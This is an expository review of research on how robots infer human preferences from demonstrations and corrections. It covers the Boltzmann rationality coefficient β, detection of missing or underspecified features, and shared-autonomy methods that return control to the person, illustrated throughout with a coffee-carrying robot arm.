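Better models of human error can help only up to a point. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward into her behaviour. A perfect planner always picks the best action, while a realistic one includes all her biases and slips. The robot has to infer both the planner and the reward from her behaviour alone.

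Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. For example, a planner can ignore the reward and always output the behaviour. If the robot assumes nothing about how its owner plans, it therefore cannot rule out any reward by watching her. More demonstrations don't help, because this holds even if the robot knows what she would do in every possible situation. Using an earlier theorem, they add that whatever the robot does, its loss would be at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward it cannot rule out.

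For an owner who always chooses x₃, all of these explanations predict the same behaviour:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| The cup far from her body | She chooses the best path |
| The cup close to her body | She chooses the worst path |
| The cup far from the laptop | She misjudges distances in a way that always leads to x₃ |
| Nothing in particular | She takes x₃ out of habit |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a robot can't rule out the last three explanations, which most people would dismiss as far-fetched, by preferring the simplest one. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to generate her behaviour, since applying the planner to the reward has to produce it. A program that generates her behaviour needs only a few more instructions to become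 a planner that ignores the reward, so the explanation that she wants nothing and just behaves this way is about as simple as any that fits.

Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few instructions, so the explanation in the second row of the table is about as simple as the one in the first.

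These results depend on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. They hold for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as changing a sign. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but don't prove, that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the far-fetched ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail.

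β is still useful despite the proof, because a robot that uses the Boltzmann model has already made an assumption about the planner. With β at zero or above, a better path is never less likely than a worse one. This rules out a person who reliably picks the worst path, one who always takes x₃ although she wants nothing, and one who consistently misjudges distances. Because the model excludes these explanations, a low β can point to a missing aspect. But if the owner does misjudge distances, the robot will infer the same low β and may look for an aspect that doesn't exist. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing reward from a Boltzmann model that describes the person wrongly.

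Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards are likely. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Some researchers specify particular biases in advance, such as short-sighted planning, and infer them together with the person's preferences. Others start with the Boltzmann model and let it adapt to a person's systematic errors, or train a model of the planner on examples where the reward is known.

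A home robot could apply the last idea by asking its owner to demonstrate a few practice tasks whose goals it already knows. Suppose she is careless in only 2 percent of these demonstrations, and the designer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she cares about something the robot cannot represent. In the three-path example, a single x₃ would then make a missing aspect about 83 percent likely. The x₃ demonstration still doesn't favour a missing aspect over carelessness, so the 5 to 1 odds come entirely from the 10 and 2 percent estimates. The robot also has to assume that she is as careful in the real task as in practice. That may not hold, because in the table case people who could easily demonstrate staying away from a laptop found another feature hard to demonstrate.

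How a person reaches a decision is also evidence of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and believe, based on his confident play, that his hand is better than hers. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning would show whether she wants to win or to flatter him. A robot cannot observe a person's reasoning, but it could ask why they chose a path.

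### When a known aspect fits by accident

In the cases so far, the robot at least had a low β to interpret. Now suppose the owner sits next to her laptop. Path x₂, which takes the cup farthest from the laptop, also takes it farthest from her, so she demonstrates x₂ three times. As before, the robot considers "only table" and "only laptop", each with β at 0 or 10.

After the third demonstration, the robot gives 93 percent probability to "only laptop" with β = 10. It doesn't raise a flag, because one of its hypotheses fits very well. It would have reached the same belief if the person had been protecting the laptop, so no threshold on β could separate the two cases. More demonstrations of x₂ would only make the robot more confident.

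This changes when she has a reason to choose differently. If she moves to another chair and x₃ becomes the path farthest from her, a single demonstration of it can undo the robot's confidence:

| What the robot has seen | Probability of "only laptop" with β = 10 | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ three times | 93% | No |
| x₂ three times and x₃ once | 1.3% | Yes |
| x₂ seven times and x₃ once | 52% | No |

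The last row shows how a correlation can hide later evidence. At β = 10, x₃ is very unlikely for someone who cares only about the laptop, but each x₂ triples the odds of β = 10 against β = 0, and seven of them are enough to outweigh the single x₃. With more values of β, the robot might choose one in between. The robot could avoid this problem by also keeping a separate estimate of β for each demonstration. It would then still notice the single x₃, but it would also notice every careless demonstration.

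Bobu and colleagues observed this kind of correlation with real people. They repeated the task in which participants kept the cup away from their bodies, but with the person starting from a different position. The 12 demonstrations fell into two clusters. In one, the cup also stayed well away from the laptop. In the other, participants ignored the laptop and took the shortest path to the goal that avoided their bodies.

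The researchers show the robot's belief after one demonstration from each cluster. For the path that also avoided the laptop, the robot put most of the probability on the laptop feature, with a high β. For the path that did not avoid it, the robot favoured no weight vector and had low confidence in all of them. Every participant had followed the same instruction, so whether the robot detected that it lacked a feature depended on the route each person took.

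When the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence stayed low overall, although β was slightly higher for the laptop hypothesis than for the others. The second cluster kept the robot from making a confident mistake, but a robot in a home might see only demonstrations like those in the first cluster.

Bobu and colleagues consider the result reasonable in both clusters, because the robot either detects that it doesn't understand or finds a feature that lets it do the task anyway. This is true as long as the person and the laptop stay where they are. If she takes the laptop to another room and comes back without it, a robot that learned to avoid the laptop has learned nothing that would keep the coffee away from her.

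### Why a richer representation needs more varied teaching

Adding features to the robot's representation makes accidental explanations more common. Suppose the robot lacks the feature the owner cares about, and each feature it does have has a one in ten chance of fitting her demonstration by accident, independently of the others. If she then gives three demonstrations in which the objects, her position and the starting point all change, a feature has to fit by accident three times, and the chance of that is one in a thousand. The chance that at least one feature explains everything the robot has seen is then:

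| Features in the representation | One demonstration, or three nearly identical ones | Three varied ones |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 0.3% |
| 30 | 96% | 3% |

With 30 features and repetitive teaching, the robot would almost always miss the problem. The real risk is higher than these figures because the robot can also combine features, and a weighted sum may fit when no single feature does.

How soon the robot rules out accidental explanations therefore depends more on how varied the teaching is than on how much of it there is. In the 2020 study, a change in the person's starting position created the correlation, so a similar change can also remove one.

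Moving an object can be more informative than moving the robot. Ngui and colleagues simulated a robot that had to learn to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it on a table. They first taught it with paths that led the arm away from the laptop. All four models they compared learned to avoid the area where the two objects had been standing, instead of learning that the laptop mattered.

They then kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop away. Since nothing else had changed, only the laptop could explain why the motion had become acceptable. One model, which used manually designed measurements of the hand's position relative to each object, now learned something close to the correct preference. Two others learned to avoid too wide an area, and the last still didn't connect the preference with the laptop.

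The researchers generated all this teaching themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would think of moving the laptop. The method also requires the robot to track the object that moves. If the owner stepped back from the table and the robot wasn't tracking her position, it would detect no change.

### A feature tied to the wrong place

Sometimes β is low even though the robot has already learned the feature the person cares about. A feature learned from examples may depend on where everything in the room was during training. If the laptop stayed in the middle of the table, the robot may have learned to avoid the middle of the table instead of the laptop. When someone later moves the laptop and the owner pushes the arm away from it, the robot cannot explain the push.

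Lourenço and colleagues argue that the robot should not simply treat this as a missing feature. If it learned a new feature every time an object moved, its representation would keep growing, and it would become more likely to find accidental explanations. Bobu and Peng make a similar point about features that the robot learned from too little data, where it should ask for more examples of the feature it has. (The robot may also have a sound feature whose importance the demonstrations failed to convey, which is the problem that Merker and colleagues study.)

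The method of Lourenço and colleagues starts when β̂, the estimate based on wasted effort, is low for a push. The robot works out how far the laptop has moved, then shifts both its planned path and the path the push produced by the same distance in the opposite direction. The shifted paths pass the laptop's old position just as the real paths pass its current one. The robot then recomputes β̂ for each of its features along the shifted paths to test whether the push would have made sense if the laptop had never moved.

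To demonstrate this, the researchers simulated a seven-joint arm with two learned features. One belonged to a laptop and the other to a vase, but the robot didn't know which object either feature depended on. The laptop then moved, and a person used a cursor to push the arm away from it. Each value in the table is the sum of a feature along a whole path, and a higher value means that the path comes closer to where the robot learned to expect the object:

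| Feature | Where the robot computes it | Planned path | Path after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Actual position | 0 | 0 |
| Laptop | Shifted to the laptop's old position | 20.13 | 18.6 |
| Vase | Actual position | 0 | 0 |
| Vase | Shifted to the laptop's old position | 0 | 0 |

At the actual position, the push changes neither feature, so the smallest push with the same effect is no push. All of the person's effort therefore seems wasted, and β̂ is low. On the shifted paths, the push reduces the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6, and no smaller push would do this, so β̂ is high for the laptop feature. β̂ stays low for the vase feature, which is zero on both paths.

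The robot concludes that the laptop feature belongs to the object that moved, and relocates the feature. From then on, when its hand is near the laptop's new position, it uses the feature's value at the corresponding point near the old one. It must also compute the joint angles that would have put its hand there, because the learned feature depends on the whole arm. It then uses the same push to adjust the relocated feature's weight. If β̂ had stayed low for every feature, the robot would have asked the person to teach it a new one.

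Lourenço and colleagues suggest that the method could also help with new objects. A robot that sees a mobile phone for the first time could test whether the laptop feature explains how people push the robot near the phone, and check the answer against later pushes. If the robot doesn't know which object has moved, it can try several shifts until one fits, but each additional shift is another chance for a feature to fit by accident.

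The evidence so far is this one worked example in simulation. Lourenço and colleagues don't report how often the method picks the wrong feature, and they leave the thresholds for high and low β̂ to be tuned in advance. The example was also easy because the vase stood far from all four paths. If it had stood next to the laptop during training, the push might have reduced both features on the shifted paths, and the robot could have relocated both.

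The method assumes that each correction concerns only one feature. Lourenço and colleagues call this a common assumption that earlier work has shown to be reasonable. But a push meant to change two known features can give a low β̂ for both, and the robot would then ask the owner to teach it features it already has.

The method also cannot repair a feature that was wrong from the start. If the robot learned about the laptop only from paths that passed on its left, the feature may be meaningless on the right, whether the laptop is in its old position or its new one. Shifting the paths would not raise β̂, and the robot would again conclude that it needs a new feature. Lourenço and colleagues leave features learned from too little data to future work, along with how to tell whether a low β̂ comes from the robot's features or from a wrong model of the person. For now, a clumsy push can fail the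 test for every feature, and the robot will then ask its owner to teach it an aspect that she may not care about.

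## Aspects the robot knows but was not clearly taught

Even if the coffee robot has a working feature for everything its owner cares about, it can learn to ignore one of those features. When she is busy keeping the cup upright, the paths she shows the robot may pass the laptop at many different distances, and the robot then learns to carry the cup uncomfortably close to the laptop.

β gives no warning here, because a person who cared only about the cup's angle would have moved in just this way. The robot infers a high β and a laptop weight near zero, which would be correct if she really didn't mind about the laptop.

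Merker and colleagues call a feature underspecified when the person cares about it but her teaching doesn't convey how. She may have had too much to think about, or the movement may have been physically difficult. The set-up can also cause the problem, for example when an obstacle stands at the edge of the workspace and no path comes near it.

Roboticists have usually taken variation across demonstrations as a sign that an aspect of the task doesn't matter. In *Learning Task Priorities from Demonstrations* (2017), a robot describes each movement both by its joint angles and by where its hand is relative to objects, and at every step it follows whichever description varied least across the demonstrations. In *Shades of Success* (2026), Genua, Prajapati and colleagues score how precisely a robot performs a task by comparing its performance with 30 successful demonstrations. If the demonstrations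 vary widely in some direction, such as the rotation of a cube on its target, the robot loses no points for deviating in that direction. This is reasonable here because scripted planners produced the demonstrations, so the variation can't be due to distraction.

### One β for each feature

To describe uneven attention, Merker and colleagues give every feature its own β:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ)).

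βᵢ is high if the demonstrations reliably follow the person's preference about feature i, and close to zero if they hardly reflect it. But βᵢ and θᵢ occur in the formula only as a product, so the demonstrations provide evidence about the product alone. Take two paths that are identical except that one is a unit farther from the laptop:

| Laptop weight θᵢ | Attention βᵢ | Probability that she shows the farther path |
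|---|---|---|
| 0 (indifferent) | 5 | 50% |
| 1 (cares) | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 (cares a little) | 5 | 73% |
| 1 (cares) | 1 | 73% |
| 1 (cares) | 5 | 99.3% |

A person who pays attention to an aspect but doesn't care about it produces the same demonstrations as a person who cares about it but pays no attention to it. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't help the robot tell them apart, because when βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ makes the data equally likely. The 73 percent rows show a milder form of the same problem.

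With a single β, the robot could avoid this confusion by considering only weight vectors of length one. That is no longer enough. Four features with separate β values have eight unknowns, and the demonstrations determine at most four products. Fixing the length of θ removes one unknown, which leaves three that the robot has to settle in some other way. (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses in general how much of a reward stays undetermined under the common models of behaviour.)

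Researchers who study choice surveys have struggled with a similar confusion. Their respondents choose between options that differ in attributes such as cost and waiting time, and some respondents seem to ignore an attribute. A popular model sorts people into those who give the attribute a certain weight and those who give it none. In one study, this model implied that 90 percent of respondents ignored cost. In *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* (2013), Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues let the model estimate both weights instead of fixing one at zero. This fitted all three of their data sets better, and for most attributes neither weight came out at zero. Many of the people who had seemed to ignore an attribute probably just cared less about it. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) also traces many high estimates of how many people ignore an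 attribute to models that were too restrictive.

In *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013) asked people why they had ignored an attribute. They concluded from the answers that it is wrong to treat every ignored attribute as having no influence. A robot can ask too, but it first has to work out which feature to ask about.

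### Finding the features that vary

In Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), a method by Merker and colleagues, the robot looks for features whose values vary widely across a person's demonstrations. If she controls a feature carefully, its value should vary less.

The robot computes the sample variance of each feature φᵢ over the first set of demonstrations. Suppose the owner's five paths pass the laptop at average distances of 10, 20, 35, 50 and 60 centimetres, while the cup tilts by 2, 3, 2, 4 and 3 degrees. The variances are 425 square centimetres and 0.7 square degrees. The robot can't compare these numbers directly, and it doesn't yet know whether 425 is a large variance for this table.

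The standard of comparison comes from simulation. For each of the 16 possible sets of attended features, given four features, the researchers simulated a person with a β of 80 for the features in the set and 0 for the others, and generated 20 demonstrations. They then drew ten of these at random, computed the variances, and repeated this 500 times. For every feature, this gives one distribution of variances for people who attended to it and another for people who didn't. Both are roughly chi-squared.

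The robot now uses Bayes' rule to compare all possible sets of neglected features. It treats the variances as independent, so it multiplies the probabilities of the individual features. Suppose the laptop's variance is six times as likely if she neglected the laptop as if she attended to it. The variances for the table, her body and the cup's angle are instead 3, 10 and 20 times as likely if she attended to those features. If the robot starts with even odds for each feature, "only the laptop" has a probability of 56 percent and "laptop and table" 19 percent. The robot chooses the most probable set and asks about the laptop.

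Irrelevant features also vary widely, and asking about the distance to an apple would waste her time. A language model, GPT-5.2, therefore filters the list beforehand. It judges whether a typical person would expect a clearly bad outcome if the robot ignored each feature. It is instructed to mark a feature as irrelevant if this is unclear.

This keeps the questions sensible for most owners, but it works against anyone with unusual preferences. In the researchers' test, a bowl on the table was one of the distractors. If the bowl is an heirloom, the robot will never ask about it, no matter how erratically the owner's demonstrations pass it. That owner may also need the question most, because the robot could have guessed ordinary preferences without asking.

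Variance can also mislead the robot. If someone wants the cup at least 30 centimetres from the laptop but doesn't care whether it is 40 or 90, that distance will vary a lot across her demonstrations, even careful ones. Someone who always leads the arm along the same comfortable path will produce low variance in features she has never thought about. Features are also often correlated, as Merker and colleagues acknowledge. If the owner sits beside her laptop and carefully keeps the cup away from herself, the cup's distance from the laptop will also vary little, whether or not she cares about it.

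The paper's introduction lists features that stay constant during teaching as one cause of underspecification. But a constant feature has zero variance, which ASQ would normally treat as a sign that the person paid careful attention to it. If the laptop always stands in a far corner, the robot may conclude that the owner has taught it about the laptop very well. Simulating the same restricted set-up would at least make the variance low for neglected features too, but the distributions for neglected and carefully taught features would then overlap, and the robot would learn little from the test.

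### Asking and relearning

After picking a feature, the robot fills in a sentence template to say, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for a few more demonstrations that take the laptop into account. If the owner cares about the laptop, she should now keep the cup away from it, and if she doesn't, the distance should keep varying. Merker and colleagues describe this request as a causal intervention because it changes her attention but not her preferences.

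It would be a mistake to pool the old and new demonstrations. The first ones would still count as evidence that the laptop doesn't matter, and in the new ones she may have let the cup tilt because the robot had asked about something else. The robot therefore uses the same θ for both sets but assumes different β values:

| Demonstrations | β for the named feature | β for the other features |
|---|---|---|
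| Before the question | Low | High |
| After the question | High | Low |

The robot then looks for the θ that best explains all the demonstrations under these assumptions, weighting each set in proportion to its size. The researchers chose the high and low values by testing them on simulated people.

### Simulated teachers

Merker and colleagues first tested this on a simulated seven-joint arm carrying coffee past a laptop and a person. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that completely neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more after the robot's question. To measure what the robot had learned, the researchers took the 20 trajectories it rated highest in a test set and scored them with the true reward.

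With one neglected feature, ASQ did better than robots that asked about random features in all four cases, and nearly as well as a robot that was told the right feature. It had little room to help when the neglected feature was height above the table, because demonstrations that got the other three features right tended to keep the cup low anyway. ASQ also did better than random questions with two neglected features, though how much better depended on which two. When the researchers added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractors, ASQ with the language-model filter did at least as well as random questions throughout.

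These tests suited the method because the simulated teachers either attended to a feature or ignored it completely, like the teachers that had produced the reference distributions. The choice surveys suggest that real people often pay partial attention, and an owner who pays a little attention to the laptop would produce a variance that fits neither distribution well. Merker and colleagues list this all-or-nothing treatment of attention as a limitation, along with the assumption that attention stays the same throughout a session.

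Each teacher also gave ten demonstrations, which is a lot to ask of someone in a kitchen. If feature values followed a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimated variance would be 47 percent of the true variance with ten demonstrations and 100 percent with three. The researchers report how much reward the robot recovered, but not how often the variance test identified the right feature. The results suggest only that it did so often enough to be useful in these scenes.

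### Twelve people and a mug

The user study addressed a different question, which was whether people teach better when the robot names the feature. Twelve people guided a real Franka arm that was carrying a mug. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from the laptop and away from people. Each person taught the robot under three conditions:

- In the unguided condition, the robot just asked for demonstrations.
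- In the rollout condition, it first performed the task as it had currently learned it.
- In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was unsure about.

Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two features, the distance to a person and the distance to the laptop, for a total of 216 demonstrations. The researchers added them to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how the learned reward changed, on a scale where 1 is the range between the worst and best test trajectories.

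The reward improved by 0.021 with explanations, but fell by 0.018 in the unguided condition and by 0.016 after people had watched the robot. The effect of the condition was significant (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001), but the gain with explanations was small, about 2 percent of the range. Watching the robot didn't help, and participants often misjudged which feature it had failed to learn.

The comparison also did not isolate the effect of the explanations, because the robot reweighted the demonstrations only in the explanation condition. Merker and colleagues separated the effects of explanation and reweighting in a further analysis. Without the reweighting, the reward in the explanation condition fell by 0.017, almost exactly as much as in the other two conditions. When they reweighted the demonstrations in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183), although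 the explanation condition still did slightly better.

So the reweighting accounts for most of the measured gain. The researchers reply that a robot may reweight only if it knows what the person was attending to, which it learns only after naming a feature. This is a fair defence of the method as a whole, but half of the reweighting doesn't depend on the explanation. The robot could discount the laptop in the first demonstrations as soon as it suspected the person was neglecting it, then weight the new ones evenly. The study doesn't report how well that would have worked.

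The explanations changed how people taught. When the robot asked about the distance to a person, the distance to the laptop varied 3.4 times as much between participants as in the unguided condition, and the cup's angle and height also varied more. This supports the assumption that people relax their control of everything the robot hasn't mentioned.

After the robot named the feature, participants on average kept the arm hardly any farther from the person than in the unguided condition (0.418 against 0.412 on the feature's scale), but the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.022 to 0.099. Some understood the robot's sentence as a request to show a safe working distance, so they brought the arm closer than before. Others thought they should keep it as far away as possible. If several members of a household answered the same question, the robot might find high variance in the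 feature it had just asked about. Merker and colleagues suggest showing a picture of the intended behaviour along with the feature's name.

Participants didn't find teaching any less work with explanations, and overall they didn't prefer having them. Five liked the explanations best, five preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred no guidance.

The explanation always named the right feature, because the researchers had chosen it. The study therefore didn't test whether the robot can detect neglect in human demonstrations. It also had no indifferent participants, since the instructions made everyone care about all four features. In the simulations, the only features with a weight of zero were the distractors that the language model was meant to remove. Neither the study nor the simulations show whether the extra demonstrations solve the original problem of distinguishing an indifferent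 owner from a distracted one. An indifferent person who hears that the robot is unsure about the laptop might well keep away from it to be helpful. The researchers propose asking first whether a feature matters at all, but leave this to future work.

### Asking for a choice instead

A person who struggled to control four things at once may not do much better the second time. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot instead shows the person two trajectories and asks which they prefer.

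Robots already learn from such choices, often starting from a belief formed from demonstrations. This is a poor starting point if the owner neglected a feature when demonstrating. Suppose the robot has inferred from her demonstrations that the laptop weight is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The precision of this belief (one divided by the variance) is 400. A single answer adds at most 4, even if the two trajectories differ so much that someone with a laptop weight of 1 would pick the farther one 98 percent of the time. The owner would have to answer about 100 questions before her choices counted for as much as her careless demonstrations.

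The researchers therefore edit the belief before the robot asks anything. They first approximate it with a multivariate bell curve, then treat the weights in three blocks:

| Features | Average weight | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | As learned from the demonstrations | As learned |
| Underspecified | 0 | 0, so every allowed weight is equally plausible |
| Irrelevant | 0 | High, so the weight stays near 0 |

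The variance test and the language-model filter determine which block a feature belongs to. The language model now classifies each feature ten times. If all ten classifications are "irrelevant", the feature's precision equals the median precision of the well-taught features, and if seven are, it is 70 percent of that median.

The robot uses this informed prior to pick the question whose answer it expects to be most informative about θ. If half of the plausible weights imply that the owner will certainly choose trajectory A and the other half imply that she will certainly choose trajectory B, her answer gives one bit of information. If the trajectories differ only in how far the cup tilts, the robot can already predict her answer and will learn almost nothing. Most of its uncertainty is now about the laptop, so it tends to pick pairs of trajectories that differ in their distance from the laptop.

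The robot can also tell her to focus on the laptop when she compares the two trajectories. It then assumes that she ignores everything else, so it sets β to zero for all the other features.

### Gains in the first few questions

The simulations covered the coffee task and a second scene in which an arm carries a sharp utensil near a stove and a person. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors. The simulations included every way of neglecting one or two relevant features, which gives 20 configurations across both scenes.

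The informed prior outperformed standard preference learning by an average of 13.0 percent after five questions and 11.3 percent after ten. The largest gap, which the abstract reports as "up to" 30.8 percent, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them. The 13.0 percent average is a better guide to what the method achieves, because 30.8 percent is the most favourable result from many combinations, each based on five random seeds.

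Comparisons with other methods help explain the gain. One robot kept the unedited belief but asked about features it had diagnosed as neglected, and it learned more slowly than the robot with the informed prior. Good questions are apparently not enough if the robot is too confident in its existing belief to learn from the answers. Another robot edited only the weights of the irrelevant features, and its results fell between those of the standard method and the informed prior.

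Unlike the user studies, these simulations relied on the robot's own diagnosis. If the robot wrongly decides that a feature is underspecified, it resets that feature's weight to zero and loses what the demonstrations had taught it. In the coffee scene, when the demonstrations had neglected the height above the table, the robot also marked at least one well-taught feature as underspecified. It began with a worse reward than a robot that knew which features were underspecified, and it needed the person's answers to relearn what it had lost. Failing to notice an underspecified feature may be harder to repair, because the robot stays confident of a wrong weight and has little reason to ask about it. *Asking Smarter Questions* leaves updating the diagnosis during questioning to future work.

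### Focusing on one feature for too long

In the simulations, telling the person what to focus on helped at first. But when only one feature was underspecified, the reward peaked after a few questions and then declined. With the standard prior, focused answers also ended up worse than unfocused ones.

This happens because the robot keeps the length of θ at or below one, so a large weight on one feature limits the weights on the others. Suppose the owner cares equally about the laptop, the table and the cup's angle, so each weight is about 0.58. The robot asks only about the laptop, and she keeps choosing the trajectory farther from it. If this raises the laptop weight to 0.9, the other two can be at most 0.31 each if they stay equal. The robot now treats the laptop as nearly three times as important as keeping the coffee in the cup. Her answers could not have prevented this, because she had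 been told to ignore the cup's angle.

A robot could widen the instruction once it has learned roughly how much the laptop matters. The researchers haven't worked out when it should do this, or whether changing the instruction halfway through would confuse people.

### Choices by real people

Twelve new participants then answered questions about the coffee task on a screen. Each participant worked in four conditions, with and without the informed prior and with and without the instruction to focus. In each condition, they answered ten questions about a task in which the laptop was underspecified and ten about a task in which the person was.

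Both the prior (F(1,11) = 126.68) and the explanation (F(1,11) = 71.92) significantly improved the learned reward, with p < 0.001 for each. Used alone, they helped about equally, and combining them helped more than their separate effects would suggest (p = 0.002). With an explanation, people found the questions easier to answer and reported less work, but they did not feel that the questions covered the task better. When people ranked the four conditions, they showed no significant preference.

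The benefit of explanations seems to conflict with the simulations, in which focused answers eventually did worse. One reason may be that the study stopped after ten questions. Another may be that a simulated person without an explanation always weighs all the features correctly, whereas a real person comparing two moving arms probably overlooks some, so focusing would help real people in a way the simulations couldn't show. Even so, one participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features without guidance.

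As in the earlier study, the researchers told the robot which features were well taught, which were underspecified and which were irrelevant. A simulated teacher had produced the imperfect demonstrations, so the participants gave none. Neither study applied the variance test to human teaching, so all the evidence that the test works comes from simulated demonstrators.

*Asking Smarter Questions* also compares the effort of making choices with the effort of guiding the arm by hand, as people did in the earlier study. On a scale from 0 to 100, physical demand averaged 3.8 for choices and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for choices and 24.2 for demonstrations, but this difference was not significant. Part of the reduction in effort comes from showing the trajectories in simulation, which the researchers did because letting a real arm perform arbitrary trajectories would have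 been unsafe.

### Features that are not on the list

To test whether the learned rewards produced sensible movements, a real robot arm carried a knife past a stove and a box representing a cat. When the first demonstrations had neglected the distance to the cat, the standard method brought the knife considerably closer to the cat than the informed prior did, even after ten questions.

Neither method would reveal that a feature measures the wrong thing, as the stove example shows. The robot measured its distance to the centre of the cooktop. A stove is large, so the knife could pass close to its edge while the measured distance still seemed safe. More questions about this feature would only teach the robot how much weight to give it.

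Both papers assume that someone has supplied a list of candidate features. The language model can only remove features from this list, and the robot can only compute variances for those that remain. If the list omits distance to the owner's body, the robot cannot check the variance of that distance.

The robot may even ask about the wrong feature. Suppose a person moves around the kitchen between demonstrations and always keeps the cup away from herself. The cup's distance from the laptop will vary widely, so the robot says it is unsure about the laptop. She gives some careful demonstrations about the laptop, but the robot gets no closer to learning what she wants. A low β for every θ might have indicated that the robot's representation was missing something. The robot could therefore check β first and look for neglected features only if its representation explains the demonstrations reasonably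 well, but neither paper tests this combination.

A longer list of features would make such gaps rarer. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) uses language to explain how a demonstration differs from a worse trajectory, and learns the reward from the features these explanations identify. But most of the features on a long list will be irrelevant to any one task, and their values will vary as much as the values of neglected features. As the list grows, the robot depends more on a language model's idea of what a typical person wants.

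## Deciding when to stop and ask

When β is low for every θ, the coffee robot has reason to doubt its representation. But the owner has just pushed the arm and the cup is still in the air, so the robot has to respond. Bobu and Peng list three options: the robot can ignore her push, learn from it in proportion to its confidence, or stop and ask her to teach it what is missing. They don't say which option suits which situation, and they consider all three viable only if the robot was right about the misalignment. Bobu and colleagues had already matched responses to settings in 2020. Work on remote-controlled arms adds a fourth option, handing control back to the person.

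### Discarding, scaling and halting

Bobu and colleagues suggest discarding unclear corrections in assistive settings, where the robot does its own task close to a person who occasionally corrects it. If her push leaves every β below the threshold ε, the robot ignores it. This prevents unintended learning, but the cup stays on the path she objected to, and she will probably push again. A false alarm can also make the robot discard useful data. When people demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table, one demonstration was inconclusive, but all 12 together gave a clear result. A robot that discarded every unclear demonstration might have had none left to combine.

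Learning in proportion to confidence suits robots whose planners can weigh several uncertain goals. Bobu and colleagues describe two versions. In the first, the robot sums its belief over β and minimises the average cost over θ. If the robot is certain that β = 0, the input doesn't change the probabilities of θ, so the robot in effect discards it. The scaled update for pushes approximates this version.

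In the second version, the robot multiplies each cost by β before averaging, so that it prioritises whatever it is most certain about. This can go wrong in the three-path example. After one demonstration of x₃, 99.9 percent of the belief is at β = 0, so the weighting removes it from the plan. That leaves only the 0.07 percent at β = 10, which favours "only laptop" by 2.7 to 1, the same odds as when the designer had fixed β at 10. The robot therefore takes x₂. All the costs in the average are now tiny, but shrinking them together doesn't change which path has the lowest cost. Weighting by β would help more if the plan also contained a goal the robot was sure of, because the doubtful preferences would then have little influence by comparison.

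They suggest that the robot stop and ask in collaborative settings, such as when a person and a robot move an object together. The person is there to answer, and the two can't do the job well while they disagree about it. Asking takes time and uses up some of the person's patience. Stopping can also be harmful, for example if the arm freezes while holding hot coffee over someone's lap.

### Handing back control

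In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot by remote control while the robot guesses her goal and adds its own movements to help. If it guesses wrong, she has to counteract those movements. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that gives up control when none of the intentions it knows can explain the person's steering.

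Each known intention has a cost function, such as the distance to a particular goal. For each one, the robot estimates

β̂ = tk / (2(C_done + C_rest − C_best)).

Here t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of action dimensions. C_done is the cost of her path so far, C_rest is the cost of the best way to finish from there, and C_best is the cost of the best complete path. The bracket is therefore the extra cost she has incurred if this was her intention. Small errors add up over a long movement, and the t in the numerator corrects for that.

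The robot then blends her command with its own:

u = α · u_person + (1 − α) · u_robot, with α = min(1, 1/β̂).

The robot uses the β̂ of the most likely intention to decide how much weight to give the person's command. Suppose an arm with seven action dimensions has been moving for ten steps, so that tk/2 is 35. If the cost of the person's path is 7 above the minimum, β̂ is 5 and her command counts for 20 percent. If the cost is 70 above the minimum, β̂ is 0.5 and she has full control. The robot starts to help once β̂ exceeds 1. Because β̂ depends on the units of the costs, the designer has to scale them so that 1 is a sensible threshold.

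Zurek and colleagues compared this with basing the help on the probability of the most likely goal. They moved the arm along the best path to a goal that the robot didn't know. β̂ stayed low for both known goals, so a person would have kept full control. The probability of one known goal quickly rose to 1, because the other fitted the movement even worse. A robot that relied on this probability would have taken over completely and headed for the wrong goal.

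They then asked 11 people to steer a simulated JACO arm with a keyboard, since the pandemic ruled out using the real one. In the first task, the robot knew the goal. In the second, people had to reach a goal the robot didn't know, and in the third, they had to pour out a cup, a skill it didn't have. The researchers compared their method with no help and with an older method that helps more as the arm gets closer to the predicted goal.

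When the robot knew the goal, people pressed fewer keys and followed the intended path more closely than they did without help, and the new method was no worse than the older one within margins the researchers had chosen. In the two unfamiliar tasks, the new method required less effort from people than the older one (p = 0.0005) and led to smaller errors (p = 0.005). Its results there were practically indistinguishable from those without help, as expected when the robot has stopped helping.

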